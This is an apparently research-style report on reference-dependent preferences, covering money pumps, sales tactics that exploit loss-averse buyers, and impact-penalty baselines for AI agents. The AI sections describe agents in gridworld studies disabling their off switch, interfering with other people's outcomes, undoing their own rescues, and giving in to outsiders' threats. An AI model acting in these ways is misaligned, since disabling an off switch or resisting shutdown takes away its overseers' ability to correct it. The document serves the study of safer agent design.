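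### Keeping the status quo unless an alternative is better in every respect

Unlike the agents so far, an agent with incomplete preferences cannot compare some pairs of options. Suppose it judges options on two criteria and has no rate for trading one off against the other. It owns (11, 2), which is better than (10, 1) on both criteria, and it has no preference between either of these and (1, 10). If it accepts any swap it has no preference against, a trader can move it from (11, 2) to (1, 10) and then to (10, 1), leaving it worse off on both criteria than when it started.

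The economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule in 1986 that prevents this. His decision-maker is unsure of the probabilities, so they consider a range and keep the status quo unless an alternative is better for every probability in it. Suppose an event has a probability somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6, and a bet wins 150 if it happens and loses 100 if it does not. The average payoff is between −25 and +50, so the decision-maker refuses. The other side of the bet averages between −50 and +25, so they refuse that too. Refusing both sides looks like loss aversion, even though the utility function has no kink.

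Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok generalised the idea in *Rational Choice with Status Quo Bias* (2005). Their agent first discards every option that is not better than the status quo on all of the agent's criteria. If any options remain, it picks the one that maximises an ordinary utility function. Otherwise it keeps the status quo. With no status quo, it maximises the same utility function.

These rules block the pump for the same reason that long-run utility did, but with several scales instead of one. Each accepted swap moves the agent up on every criterion, so no chain of swaps can leave it with something worse than it started with. However, the agent also refuses some swaps that offer a large gain on one criterion for a small loss on the other, such as (10, 10) for (9, 100). If it considers only one swap at a time, it also misses sure improvements. Suppose a trader would give it (9, 100)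 for (10, 10), and then (50, 90) for (9, 100). The two swaps together would leave it far better off on both criteria, but it refuses the first. Adding criteria makes refusals more common, and the agent's final holdings depend heavily on its initial ones. Anyone who can change what the agent regards as the status quo, as sellers do when they shift a buyer's expectations, can change which offers it accepts.

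The philosopher Elliott Thornley's online essay *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) suggests a more permissive rule for agents with incomplete preferences. An agent can swap freely between options it cannot rank, so long as it never chooses something worse than an option it has already turned down. Such an agent may trade (11, 2) for (1, 10), but will then refuse (10, 1), which is worse than the (11, 2) it gave up. It misses fewer opportunities than Bewley's decision-maker, but its choices depend on its past as well as on what is on offer. *Money-Pump Arguments* raises objections to agents that escape pumps by sticking to earlier resolutions. The agent also has to remember what it has turned down, so a trader who can erase that memory can run the original pump again.

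## Testing reference points that move

An agent that compares each swap with its current holdings, and counts losses double, never accepts a swap that lowers the plain value of what it has. This protection fails if a trader can first get the agent to compare the deal with something else, such as a good it has only on loan or a purchase it has come to expect. The agent then counts turning the deal down as a loss, so loss aversion makes it more willing to accept.

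### A free trial

Suppose a good is worth 10 to an agent with λ = 2, and the agent counts money it pays as a loss. Gaining the good scores +10 and paying a price p scores −2p, so the agent would pay up to 5. The seller then lends the agent the good for a week, and the good becomes part of the agent's reference point. Giving the good back would now score −20, so the agent would pay up to 10 to keep it.

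If ordinary spending does not count as a loss, paying p lowers the agent's utility by only p, so the agent pays up to 10 before the trial and up to 20 after it.

The trial doubles the highest price the agent will pay in both cases, but it harms the agent only when the agent doesn't count spending as a loss, because it may then pay 20 for something worth 10. An agent that does count spending as a loss would, without the trial, refuse prices between 5 and 10 that would leave it better off. The trial raises its limit from 5 to 10, so it accepts them.

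Which case applies depends on the agent's reference point for money. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2004), in *The impact of consumer loss aversion on pricing*, list three candidates. If the reference point is the buyer's current wealth, all spending is a loss. If it is customary spending or the regular price, only paying more than that is a loss. Kőszegi and Rabin cite evidence that buyers do not treat budgeted spending as a loss, so a planned purchase is probably the more dangerous case.

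A tester can run the same trial on any agent by finding the most it would pay for a good, lending it the good, and then finding the most it would pay again. The agent should know the good well beforehand, since the loan can also teach it what the good is worth.

### Expectations as the reference point

An agent doesn't need to hold a good to become attached to it. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, where the reference point r is the agent's recent expectation, total utility is

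u(c | r) = m(c) + Σ μ(m_k(c_k) − m_k(r_k)).

The term m(c) is consumption utility, the ordinary value of the outcome c. The sum adds gain-loss utility separately for each dimension k, such as shoes and money. In the simplest version, μ(x) is ηx for gains and ηλx for losses, where η is the weight on gain-loss utility. If the agent expected a gamble, it compares the outcome with each of the gamble's possible results and averages the comparisons, weighted by the probability of each result.

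In this model λ applies only to the gain-loss part. With η = 1 and λ = 3, gaining a unit of value adds 2 in total and losing one subtracts 4. The examples below use these values, which give the same two-to-one ratio as in the free trial.

An agent's expectations also have to match what it does. A *personal equilibrium* is a plan that the agent will want to carry out once it expects to carry it out. Suppose a good worth 10 has a known price p. A buyer who expects not to buy it gains 20 from having it and loses 4p by paying, so she buys only if p is at most 5. A buyer who expects to buy it would lose 40 by going without and gain only 2p, so she buys at any price up to 20. Between 5 and 20, buying and not buying are both personal equilibria.

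The *preferred personal equilibrium* is whichever of these plans has the highest expected utility in advance. When the price is known, gains and losses don't affect this choice, so she buys if the price is at most 10.

A seller therefore can't overcharge this buyer with a fixed price that she knows when she makes her plan. But the seller can overcharge her by raising the price afterwards, as in the lowball tactic. If she firmly expects to pay x, she will pay up to 10 + x/2 when the price changes. A car dealer who promises a price of 4 can raise it to 12, and one who promises 10 can raise it to 15. Once she is used to 15, the dealer can ask for 17.5, and with further rounds the price approaches 20.

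She could escape by switching to a plan not to buy, which is also a personal equilibrium and gives her higher utility. But her reference point takes time to catch up with her beliefs. In an example from Kőszegi and Rabin, somebody learns that a long-expected $100 is not coming, and five minutes later still feels its absence as a loss. A dealer who insists on an immediate answer exploits this delay.

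Disappointment can also make an agent work for less. Kőszegi and Rabin model a taxi driver who decides after the morning whether to drive in the afternoon. Suppose the afternoon's effort costs her 100, and she had thought she was equally likely to work or go home. She needs at least 100 to continue if the morning pays what she expected, but she will continue for 80 if it pays 60 less. An employer who exaggerates the morning's pay could therefore get the afternoon's work for less than it costs her.

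Some shifts in expectation do no harm. *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* applies the same model to gambles and reports that expecting to take a risk reduces aversion to it. Like the 1,000-unit agent with λ = 2, the agent in this model refuses an unexpected coin flip to win 150 or lose 100. If it had expected to take the flip, it would accept it for any prize of 100 or more. The expectation makes it accept favourable coin flips it would otherwise refuse, but no unfavourable ones.

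### Sales that make the regular price acceptable

The car dealer has to break a promise, but *Regular prices and sales* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2014) shows that a monopolist can overcharge the same buyer while being completely open about its prices. The monopolist announces how often it will charge each price, and the buyer makes a plan. The monopolist then draws a price at random, and she decides whether to buy.

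The good is again worth 10 to her. Suppose the seller charges 5 a quarter of the time and 13.33 otherwise. She has three plans to consider.

| Plan | Average change in plain value | Expected utility, with gains and losses | Would she carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never buy | 0 | 0 | No, she would buy at 5 |
| Buy only at 5 | +1.25 | −4.375 | Yes |
| Buy at both prices | −1.25 | −4.375 | Yes |

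As with the shoes that might be free, she knows she would buy at the low price. This rules out her best plan, never buying, so she must choose between the other two.

If she buys only at 5, she is unsure whether she will get the good and whether she will spend anything. This uncertainty lowers her expected utility by 5.625. If she buys at both prices, she is sure to get the good and only the price is uncertain, which lowers her expected utility by 3.125. The smaller loss exactly offsets the high price, so she is indifferent between the two plans, and the model assumes that she then buys at both prices. She pays 11.25 on average for something worth 10.

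Her preferences are inconsistent over time. When she sees the price of 5, buying is her best response to the expectations she already has. She does not consider that she has those expectations because she is the kind of buyer who accepts 5.

The seller can do better with several sale prices. If the price is 5 a tenth of the time, any plan the buyer would carry out also includes buying at 5.75. That supports a slightly higher sale price, and so on. In the best scheme that Heidhues and Kőszegi report for these values, sale prices run from 5 to about 8.1 and the regular price is about 14.7. The seller charges the regular price about 62% of the time, so the buyer pays about 11.6 on average. (Extending their two-price formula to these sale prices gives a regular price nearer 15.6, so 14.7 may be slightly low.) The seller uses only one regular price because the buyer dislikes uncertainty about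 it, and the seller would have to lower the average price to compensate her.

If expectations do not affect how she values money, the best prices are spread evenly from 10 to 20 and average 15. This matches the free trial, where the agent was also more vulnerable when spending did not count as a loss.

The scheme works only if the seller can commit to holding sales. Once the buyer expects to buy, the seller would rather skip the sale, so it must have a reputation to protect. The seller also needs to know what the good is worth to the buyer, since a buyer who values it at 30 does well at all of these prices.

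Supermarkets combine stable regular prices with frequent, variable sales, but Heidhues and Kőszegi know of no compelling evidence that this mechanism matters more than other explanations for sales. The discounts in the example, about 45% to 66%, are also much larger than the 22% average they cite for supermarkets. Assuming weaker loss aversion would narrow the gap.

The scheme can succeed even if the buyer does not work all of it out. *Regular Prices and Sales* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2011), an earlier version of the paper, describes a buyer who arrives expecting to buy nothing. She buys whenever the lowest price appears, learns that she sometimes ends up with the good, and becomes willing to pay slightly more. In time she buys at every sale price. If she also sees that planning to pay the regular price would make paying it less painful, she buys at that price too. Heidhues and Kőszegi offer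 this as an informal argument, without a full model.

### Bargains in short supply

A shop can create the same attachment by running out of stock. Rosato (2012), in *Selling Substitute Goods to Loss-Averse Consumers*, considers a shop with two similar goods and customers who each want only one. In his example, scaled up to whole numbers, the better good is worth 60 to every customer and costs the shop 36. The other is worth 40 and costs 20. If the shop had to keep everything in stock, it would sell only the better good, at 60, and make 24 per customer.

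Instead, the shop announces that it will sell the better good for 30, but has only enough for a quarter of its customers. Everyone else can buy the other good for 60. The bargain price is low enough that no customer can credibly plan to stay away. Customers therefore expect to buy something, and those who miss the bargain pay 60 for a good worth 40 because going home with nothing would feel worse. The shop loses 6 on each bargain but makes 28.5 per customer overall. Customers pay an average of 52.5 for goods worth an average of 45.

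Discounting the better good gives customers more to lose by missing it, so they will pay more for the substitute. Rosato gives the example of Best Buy, an American electronics chain. On the day after Thanksgiving in 2011, it advertised a higher-resolution television for $599.99, in limited quantities, and a similar lower-resolution one for $799.99.

The customers in this model know both prices and their exact chance of getting the bargain, so disclosure does not protect them. American advertising guidelines allow such offers if the shop says supplies are limited, and Rosato argues that allowing them could leave consumers worse off.

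Someone who sells nothing to the buyer can also change her expectations. Karle and Peitz (2016), in *De-Targeting*, model a website that knows which type of product, such as a type of hotel, suits a buyer before she knows it herself. If it shows her only the relevant hotels, a low price among them has a large effect on what she expects to pay, and the hotels compete hard on price. If it also shows her hotels that she will never book, she thinks she is less likely to end up in any particular one. Each low price then has less effect on her expectations, and prices rise. The website does this on behalf of the advertisers if the extra advertising is cheap enough.

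### The best option so far

Someone looking for a house or a job often has to accept or reject each option before seeing the next. *Optimal Stopping with Behaviorally Biased Agents* (Kleinberg, Kleinberg and Oren, 2020) studies an agent whose reference point is the best option seen so far. If the agent accepts an option worth less than that, it subtracts an extra penalty proportional to the difference. It knows how likely each future value is, plans ahead perfectly, and must accept the last option if it has rejected all the others.

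Suppose λ = 2, so the extra penalty equals the shortfall. The first option is worth 53. The second has a 10% chance of being worth 1,000 and is otherwise worth nothing, so it averages 100. If the agent rejects the 53 and waits, it has a 90% chance of getting nothing. The expected penalty is therefore 47.7, which lowers the score for waiting to 52.3, so the agent takes the 53. Without the first option it would have received 100 on average, so a rival can keep it away from the second option by offering it 53 first.

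Kleinberg and colleagues prove that an agent without loss aversion can get up to λ times as much on average as an agent with it, and that somebody who saw every option in advance could get up to λ + 1 times as much. These factors are 2 and 3 at λ = 2, and 10 and 11 at λ = 10. Some sequences of options come arbitrarily close to these limits. Here λ is the ratio used throughout this report, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues write λ for the extra penalty alone, which is one less.

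The losses arise because a more loss-averse agent stops earlier. Adding an option at the end of the sequence never lowers the average value of what the agent chooses, but adding one at the beginning can divide that value by as much as λ. Foresight stopped the simplest money pumps, but it does not prevent these losses, because the agent correctly foresees the penalty and stops early to avoid it.

The order in which options arrive matters a great deal. If it is random, the gap between the agent and somebody with perfect hindsight grows only with the logarithm of λ. An agent is therefore much safer if it can shuffle its options or ask for them in an order nobody else has chosen.

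A higher reference point sometimes helps. Suppose the first option is worth 1 and the second is equally likely to be worth 3 or 0. With λ above 2, an agent that starts with a reference point of 0 takes the 1. An agent that has already missed something worth 2 would count the 1 as a loss anyway, so it waits and gets 1.5 on average.

### Who can move the reference point

These reference points differ in who can move them and in what it costs to do so.

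| Reference point | Who can move it | Cost of moving it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed state | Only someone who can rewrite the agent's objective | Getting that access |
| Current holdings, updated quickly | Anyone who can lend the agent something | A short loan |
| Average of past holdings, updated slowly | Anyone who can keep lending | A long loan |
| Recent expectations | Anyone the agent believes | Real bargains, advertising, or a damaged reputation |
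| Best option so far | Anyone who can make an early offer | Honouring the offer if the agent accepts |

Whether a free trial is profitable can depend on how fast the reference point moves. Suppose the agent will pay at most 10 before the trial and 20 once it is fully attached, and each day of lending costs the seller 1. If the reference point covers half the remaining distance each day, the first three days raise the most the agent will pay by 5, 2.5 and 1.25. A three-day trial then earns the seller an extra 8.75 at a cost of 3. If the reference point covers only a tenth of the remaining distance each day, the first day raises the price by 1 and later days raise it by less, so no trial makes a profit.

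However, a slow reference point also takes longer to recover, so if somebody shifts it, the agent will overpay for longer, including to sellers who did not pay for the trial. A patient seller with regular customers can afford to shift even a slow reference point.

A fixed reference point avoids all of this but can become outdated. If the reference point is not owning the good, and all spending counts as a loss, the agent never pays more than 5, with or without a trial, so it can't be overcharged. But it keeps missing purchases at prices between 5 and 10.

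### Protecting the agent

The buyer facing random sales would be safe if she could commit to a plan. Committing to stay away would give her 0 instead of −4.375. If plain value is the right measure, she should commit to buying only at prices up to 10, which would gain her 1.25 on average. Her own utility scores this plan as low as always buying, so she has no reason to prefer it unless she accepts that measure. Rosato assumes that shoppers cannot commit to staying away from the shop, and his bait would fail without that assumption.

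The agent could instead ignore expectations that a counterpart has created. It would use an announced sale to predict prices, but measure gains and losses from what it expected before the announcement. This protects the agent only if the earlier expectation was harmless. Heidhues and Kőszegi find that if a buyer arrives expecting to buy, and cares enough about that expectation, she is already attached to the product and the seller doesn't need sales. The agent also has to know where its expectations came from, which is difficult if a website has been choosing what the agent sees.

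An agent avoids the problem more completely if it adds the good and the money together before counting gains or losses. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, a buyer who does this will pay up to what the good is worth to her and no more, whatever she expected. The sales scheme fails against her because it depends on the buyer counting a missing good as a loss and the money saved as a separate, smaller gain. The free trial fails for the same reason.

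Market conditions can also protect the buyer. If two sellers must announce their prices before she chooses between them and forms her expectations, she will not choose a scheme that leaves her worse off, so both sellers offer a single fixed price. Effort in checking the price can protect her too. For a good worth 10, once checking costs her more than 5, even a free offer would not tempt her if she had planned to stay at home. Heidhues and Kőszegi show that the seller then charges one fixed price, reduced by the cost of checking.

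The simplest safeguard is a rule never to pay more for a good than its consumption value, however strongly the agent expects to own it. Kőszegi and Rabin's buyer could follow this rule because her utility includes consumption utility. An agent that values only gains and losses has no consumption value to compare with the price, so its designer would have to supply one.

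## Choosing the baseline for an impact penalty

In the cases so far, other people moved the agent's reference point. A designer can also write one into an agent, for instance to limit the damage it does. Suppose a robot earns a reward for crossing a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot walks straight through it. The designer could add a rule about vases, but would then have to think of everything else in the room. An *impact penalty* instead reduces the agent's reward for any change it makes to the world, measured against a baseline.

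The penalty can't be a flat ban on irreversible changes, because some tasks require them. Making an omelette, for example, requires breaking eggs. A suitable penalty is small enough that the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty for breaking the eggs, but large enough to deter the agent from walking through the vase to save a second or two.

### Measuring the change

The general form comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. At each step the agent receives

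r(sₜ, aₜ) − w · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here r is the task reward, sₜ₊₁ is the state the agent's action leads to, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state at the same moment. The function d measures the deviation between the two states, and w is the weight of the penalty.

An obvious choice for d is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. But this *unreachability* measure hits its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues propose *relative reachability* instead, which counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

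d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum runs over all |S| possible states x. R(s; x) is 1 if the agent is in x, shrinks by a constant factor for each step the agent needs to reach x, and is 0 if the agent can never reach it. Suppose a room has ten possible arrangements, the vase is intact in six of them, and distance doesn't matter. Breaking the vase rules out those six arrangements, so the penalty is 0.6. The penalty for damage that rules out only one arrangement is 0.1.

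*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer picks some auxiliary reward functions, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most that the agent could go on to earn from the i-th one after taking action a in state s. If ∅ means doing nothing, the penalty for a is

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Suppose the agent could earn 10, 6 and 4 from three auxiliary goals if it did nothing, and 10, 3 and 5 if it acted. The absolute changes are 0, 3 and 1, which add up to 4. Dividing by the do-nothing total of 20 gives a penalty of 0.2. The auxiliary goals needn't resemble what the designer wants. In Turner and colleagues' experiments they were random, and in one task five were enough to prevent the side effect.

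Relative reachability counts only losses, which is the most extreme form of loss aversion. Attainable utility preservation also penalizes gains. Turner and colleagues include them because an agent facing shutdown can do more if it disables its off switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalize that. Both measures change slope at the baseline, so the baseline doesn't cancel out even when the agent can't influence it. It would cancel if d were the plain difference between two values, as in the invariance proof.

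### The starting state

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. It works well if only the agent changes anything. Otherwise the agent is penalized for changes that other people make, so it has a reason to prevent those changes.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a *gridworld*, a small simulated board on which an agent moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner, while the agent has to reach a goal elsewhere. Pushing the sushi off the belt doesn't change how quickly the agent can get there. An agent with a starting-state baseline still pushes it off, because once someone eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. This kind of behaviour is called *interference*.

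Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, later formally defined an incentive to interfere. An agent has this incentive if, when it is scored only on side effects, it can do better than by following the default course of action, such as doing nothing. They rewarded an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, and it removed the sushi in every episode. When they stopped rewarding it for tasks that would have become impossible anyway, it left the sushi alone. In a version that used a neural network to approximate the reward, the same change cut interference from 0.64 to 0.05 incidents per episode.

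Krakovna and colleagues proved that this repair works when nothing in the world is random, but chance makes it harder. Suppose a visitor has a 10% chance of coming in and knocking over a vase. The agent shouldn't stop the visitor, but it also shouldn't break the vase on days when nobody comes. It therefore needs to know what would have happened on that particular day, not just the average over possible days. A simulator can work this out by replaying the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do it outside a simulator.

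### The world without the agent

The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began. In that world the diner eats the sushi, so the agent has no reason to prevent it.

The baseline can give the agent a reason to undo its own work when its task is to prevent something. In another gridworld, a vase is on a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and draws a penalty at every step. Suppose the penalty is 1 per step and 15 steps remain. Leaving the vase safe brings a total penalty of 15, while putting it back brings a penalty only for the few steps until it breaks. The agent therefore collects its 50, puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*.

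The problem comes partly from the reward, which the agent gets for taking the vase off the belt rather than for the vase being intact. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, Krakovna said that in the first version of this gridworld the agent repeatedly put the vase back on the belt and took it off again to collect more reward. She stopped this by arranging the board so that the agent couldn't catch up with a vase it had put back.

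The baseline also becomes less relevant with time. After a year of work, the agent would compare the present with a world in which it had done nothing that whole time.

### Doing nothing for one step

Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to avoid offsetting. It compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized once, when it takes the vase off the belt. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the agent receives no further penalty and has no reason to put it back.

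In its simplest form, this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it lands, the baseline already includes the fall, so the agent isn't penalized for the breakage. The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, in which the agent forecasts what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing, and what would happen if it did nothing from the start. It is penalized for the difference. Turner and colleagues compare the two forecasts at one later moment, while Krakovna and colleagues take a weighted average over all later moments.

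The forecast can change the penalty a great deal. In Turner and colleagues' off-switch example, a one-step comparison gives the agent a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, because an agent that waited could still disable it at the next step. Comparing with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250 at the discount factor used in their experiments.

Even with forecasts, the agent has no reason to undo a delayed effect that it has already set up. In the 2020 paper's example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a broken vase and 0 for the door itself. The agent receives the penalty of 1 when it opens the door, because the forecast includes the broken vase. Leaving the door open then adds no further penalty. Closing it doesn't cancel the first penalty, and adds another 1 if the penalty counts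 gains, because a saved vase now differs from the baseline. With the inaction baseline, the agent would receive a penalty of 1 for leaving the door open and none for closing it.

A driving agent has the same problem at a red light. It is penalized for the predicted collision with a pedestrian when it accelerates. By the time it reaches the light, the default is to keep driving, so it gets no further penalty for running the light and would probably get one for braking.

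### Results in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tried every combination of baseline and measure in their 2018 paper. In a third gridworld, the agent must push a box out of its way, and the shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner.

| Desired behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the diner's sushi alone | Relative reachability and attainable utility fail; unreachability passes | All pass | All pass |
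| Keep the rescued vase off the belt | All pass | Most versions fail | All pass |
| Keep the box out of the corner | Unreachability fails; the others pass | Unreachability fails; the others pass | Unreachability fails; the others pass |

Unreachability passes the sushi test only because the agent can't restore the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and has no effect. With the inaction baseline, a few versions pass the vase test because they ignore reversible changes and count only losses. These versions don't penalize taking the vase off the belt, so the agent has nothing to offset.

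An agent with no penalty does well in the sushi and vase tests, scoring 0.8 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 is ideal, so the failures there come from the penalty itself. These failures are more informative than the passes. For each combination, Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight w that gave the best results on a score the agent couldn't see, so a combination that failed did so even at its best weight. A designer in a new setting would have no such score to help find a weight that passes.

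Tests on five gridworlds by Turner and colleagues mostly agree with the results from Krakovna's group. Turner and colleagues' full method, which uses the stepwise baseline and penalizes gains as well as losses, passed all five. With a starting-state baseline, the agent blocked a pallet on its way to a person and disabled its off switch. With the inaction baseline, it failed only by putting the vase back. When the penalty covered only losses, it failed only by disabling the switch. The one disagreement is over the off switch. In Krakovna and colleagues' version of that test, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty that used a starting-state baseline.

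### Krakovna's tradeoff

These results made the stepwise baseline look clearly best, and Krakovna thought so at the time, but the door and red light examples changed her mind. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), posted under her online name, she argues that the feature that prevents offsetting also makes the baseline handle delayed effects badly, because it removes every reason to undo an earlier action. This is good when the action was the goal of the task, like rescuing the vase, but bad when it was only a means, like opening the door. A starting-state baseline avoids this dilemma but brings back interference.

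Krakovna prefers to return to the inaction baseline and change the task reward. If the agent earns a reward at every step while the vase is intact, rather than once for rescuing it, it will keep the vase safe as long as that reward exceeds the penalty per step. It will also close the door, since the task doesn't reward leaving it open. If the designer can't change the reward and the agent is rarely rewarded, she suggests restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward. The rescued vase then becomes part of the new baseline. The agent still needs forecasts at each restart and at the end to catch effects that haven't happened yet.

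*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) raises three objections to the first repair. First, a reward large enough to protect the finished task may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of finishing it. Second, many tasks have no clear moment of completion. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing the task has a reason to resist shutdown. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna on AXRP, added that nobody could list all the good consequences of something like a cure for cancer. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult and called the choice of baseline an open question.

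Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal model to distinguish the two kinds of offsetting. The agent would leave alone whatever follows from reaching its goal, but could undo anything else. It would leave the vase safe, because that follows from the rescue, but could stop the draught from the open door, because the draught doesn't follow from reaching the shop. The method requires a causal model of the task, and it isn't clear how to apply it to tasks without a distinct goal.

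One commenter on Krakovna's post suggested comparing each outcome with the current state. Turner liked the idea but replied that a running agent would then count being switched off as a huge change and try to avoid it. In another comment, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the stepwise penalty is also dynamically inconsistent.

### When doing nothing is not safe

Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the counterexample of a car on a winding road, which crashes if the driver does nothing. An agent using the stepwise baseline therefore gets no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats, because the crash would have ruined them anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but somebody has to specify that default for each kind of task.

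Lindner and colleagues also point out that small actions can have large, unpredictable effects. If moving across a room eventually changes the weather, almost everything the agent does is a large deviation from inaction. The better the agent can predict these effects, the less it will do. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, because random disturbances would blur both in the same way. They knew of no working method that did this.

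The forecasts have a similar weakness. They assume that the agent does nothing after its next action, so if a robot jumps, they would show it never preparing to land. Lindner and colleagues suggest basing the forecasts on the agent's actual plan instead.

No baseline specifies which changes are bad. In one example, an agent runs a chemical plant and incurs a penalty for each kilogram of waste. It picks the reaction that produces the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and another reaction would give off only oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight w doesn't help, because the plant either stops or risks releasing the toxic waste.

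The penalty weight w is hard to set. The usual advice is to start with w high enough that the agent does nothing, then reduce it until the agent begins to work. If the useful range is narrow, a single reduction can skip it and turn an idle agent into a harmful one. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode and with it every auxiliary goal, so the scaled penalty is exactly 1 and the net reward for finishing is 1 − w. The agent therefore never finishes if w is above 1. *RLVP* (2026) reports an extreme case with a different kind of penalty, in which agents trained on the penalty alone, with no reward for results, never completed their task.

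### Work from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has improved the other parts of the penalty more than it has settled the choice of baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes an agent that imagines the effects of its actions before acting. It still uses the stepwise baseline, for the reasons Turner and colleagues gave: the agent is penalized only once for each effect, and is not penalized for doing nothing.

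*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five goals, in order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having low impact and doing the task. The low-impact term compares what the agent expects after its action with what it believes now, as if the world would otherwise stand still. This is close to the current-state baseline that worried Turner. But deference outweighs low impact in Nayebi's design, so the agent should still accept being switched off. Nayebi says that existing ways to measure impact work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), but that agents working for hours will need richer data.

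Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid guessing the penalty's weight by raising it after the agent does harm and lowering it otherwise. However, their guarantee assumes that the designer has named a harmless baseline action, which they say can be difficult. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes the baseline for measuring how much an agent has changed its environment from the baseline for judging how well it has done. An agent that stands by while a vase breaks can stay close to the first baseline and still do badly against the second.

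### How other parties can use the baseline

No one in these gridworlds tries to exploit the penalty. The following analysis is original to this report and applies the three baselines to a hypothetical case.

A robot gets a reward of 10 for sorting the day's parcels in a storeroom that also holds vases and fuel. At the end of the day, it loses 1 for each vase or litre of fuel that it would have in the baseline but doesn't (w = 1). Like relative reachability, this penalty gives no credit for gains. The robot's forecasts include what other people will do. An outsider can smash 30 vases, and the robot knows that the outsider will do what they say they will.

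The outsider can threaten to smash the vases unless the robot hands over 5 litres of fuel, or unless it stops sorting. They can also carry 30 vases out of the room, and fetching them back would lower the robot's score by 8 through lost work. The table shows what the robot does in each case, with its total score for that choice and for the alternative. Each total includes the 10 for sorting, unless the robot stops sorting.

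| Baseline | "Give me fuel or I smash the vases" | "Stop sorting or I smash the vases" | Vases carried out of the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Pays (5 against −20) | Stops (0 against −20) | Fetches them (2 against −20) |
| Inaction, if the outsider would have treated an idle robot the same way | Refuses (10 against 5) | Stops (0 against −20) | Leaves them (10 against 2) |
| Inaction, if the outsider is reacting to the robot's earlier work | Pays (5 against −20) | Stops (0 against −20) | Fetches them (2 against −20) |
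| Stepwise inaction | Refuses (10 against 5) | Stops (0 against −20) | Leaves them (10 against 2) |

With a starting-state baseline, the robot would hand over as much as 30 litres to save the vases. The outsider doesn't need to threaten it, because anyone who disturbs the room can make the robot restore it, or demand something in return for putting things back.

With a stepwise baseline, the robot refuses to hand over fuel. If it does nothing, the outsider smashes the vases, so the baseline already includes the broken vases. The robot is penalised for the fuel it gives away but not rewarded for the vases it saves. If the penalty also counted gains as impact, giving in would score even worse, at −25. Refusing makes the robot hard to extort, but its owner might gladly have given up 5 litres of fuel to save 30 vases.

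The same robot obeys an outsider's order to stop sorting. The outsider leaves the vases alone if the robot does nothing, so the baseline has no broken vases, and any that the outsider smashes in response to the sorting count against the robot. Without the penalty, the robot would ignore the order and earn its 10. The penalty therefore gives a rival a way to halt the robot that they wouldn't otherwise have.

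A promise can work as well as a threat. Suppose the rival offers to donate 30 new vases if the robot stays idle. The stepwise baseline includes the new vases, so sorting the parcels counts as losing the vases, and the robot again chooses idling, which scores 0, over sorting, which scores −20. With a starting-state baseline, the robot would ignore the offer and sort.

The inaction baseline is harder to predict, because it depends on what the outsider would have done if the robot had never acted. If they would have threatened an idle robot, the vases are broken in the baseline and the robot refuses to pay. If they are responding to something the robot did earlier, the vases are intact in the baseline and it pays. An outsider who understands this can wait until the robot has done some work and make the threat depend on that work.

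An outsider can also remove the robot's penalty for doing harm. Suppose a shortcut runs through 20 vases, and the outsider promises to smash them if the robot doesn't. The vases are then broken in both inaction baselines, as the car seats were in the crash, so the robot isn't penalized for taking the shortcut. A robot with a starting-state baseline is penalized for the broken vases whichever route it takes, so it has no reason to go around them either, although it would give something up to stop the outsider.

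Changing the penalty weight w doesn't solve the problem for the stepwise robot. The outsider can demand 5 litres of fuel and threaten to burn the parcels the robot is sorting if it refuses. Handing over the fuel scores 10 − 5w and refusing scores 0, so the robot complies if w is below 2. When the outsider tells it to stop sorting or lose the vases, carrying on scores 10 − 30w and stopping scores 0, so it stops if w is above 1/3. Every weight therefore leaves the robot open to at least one of the demands, and weights between 1/3 and 2 leave it open to both.

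## Telling threats from offers, and pricing both

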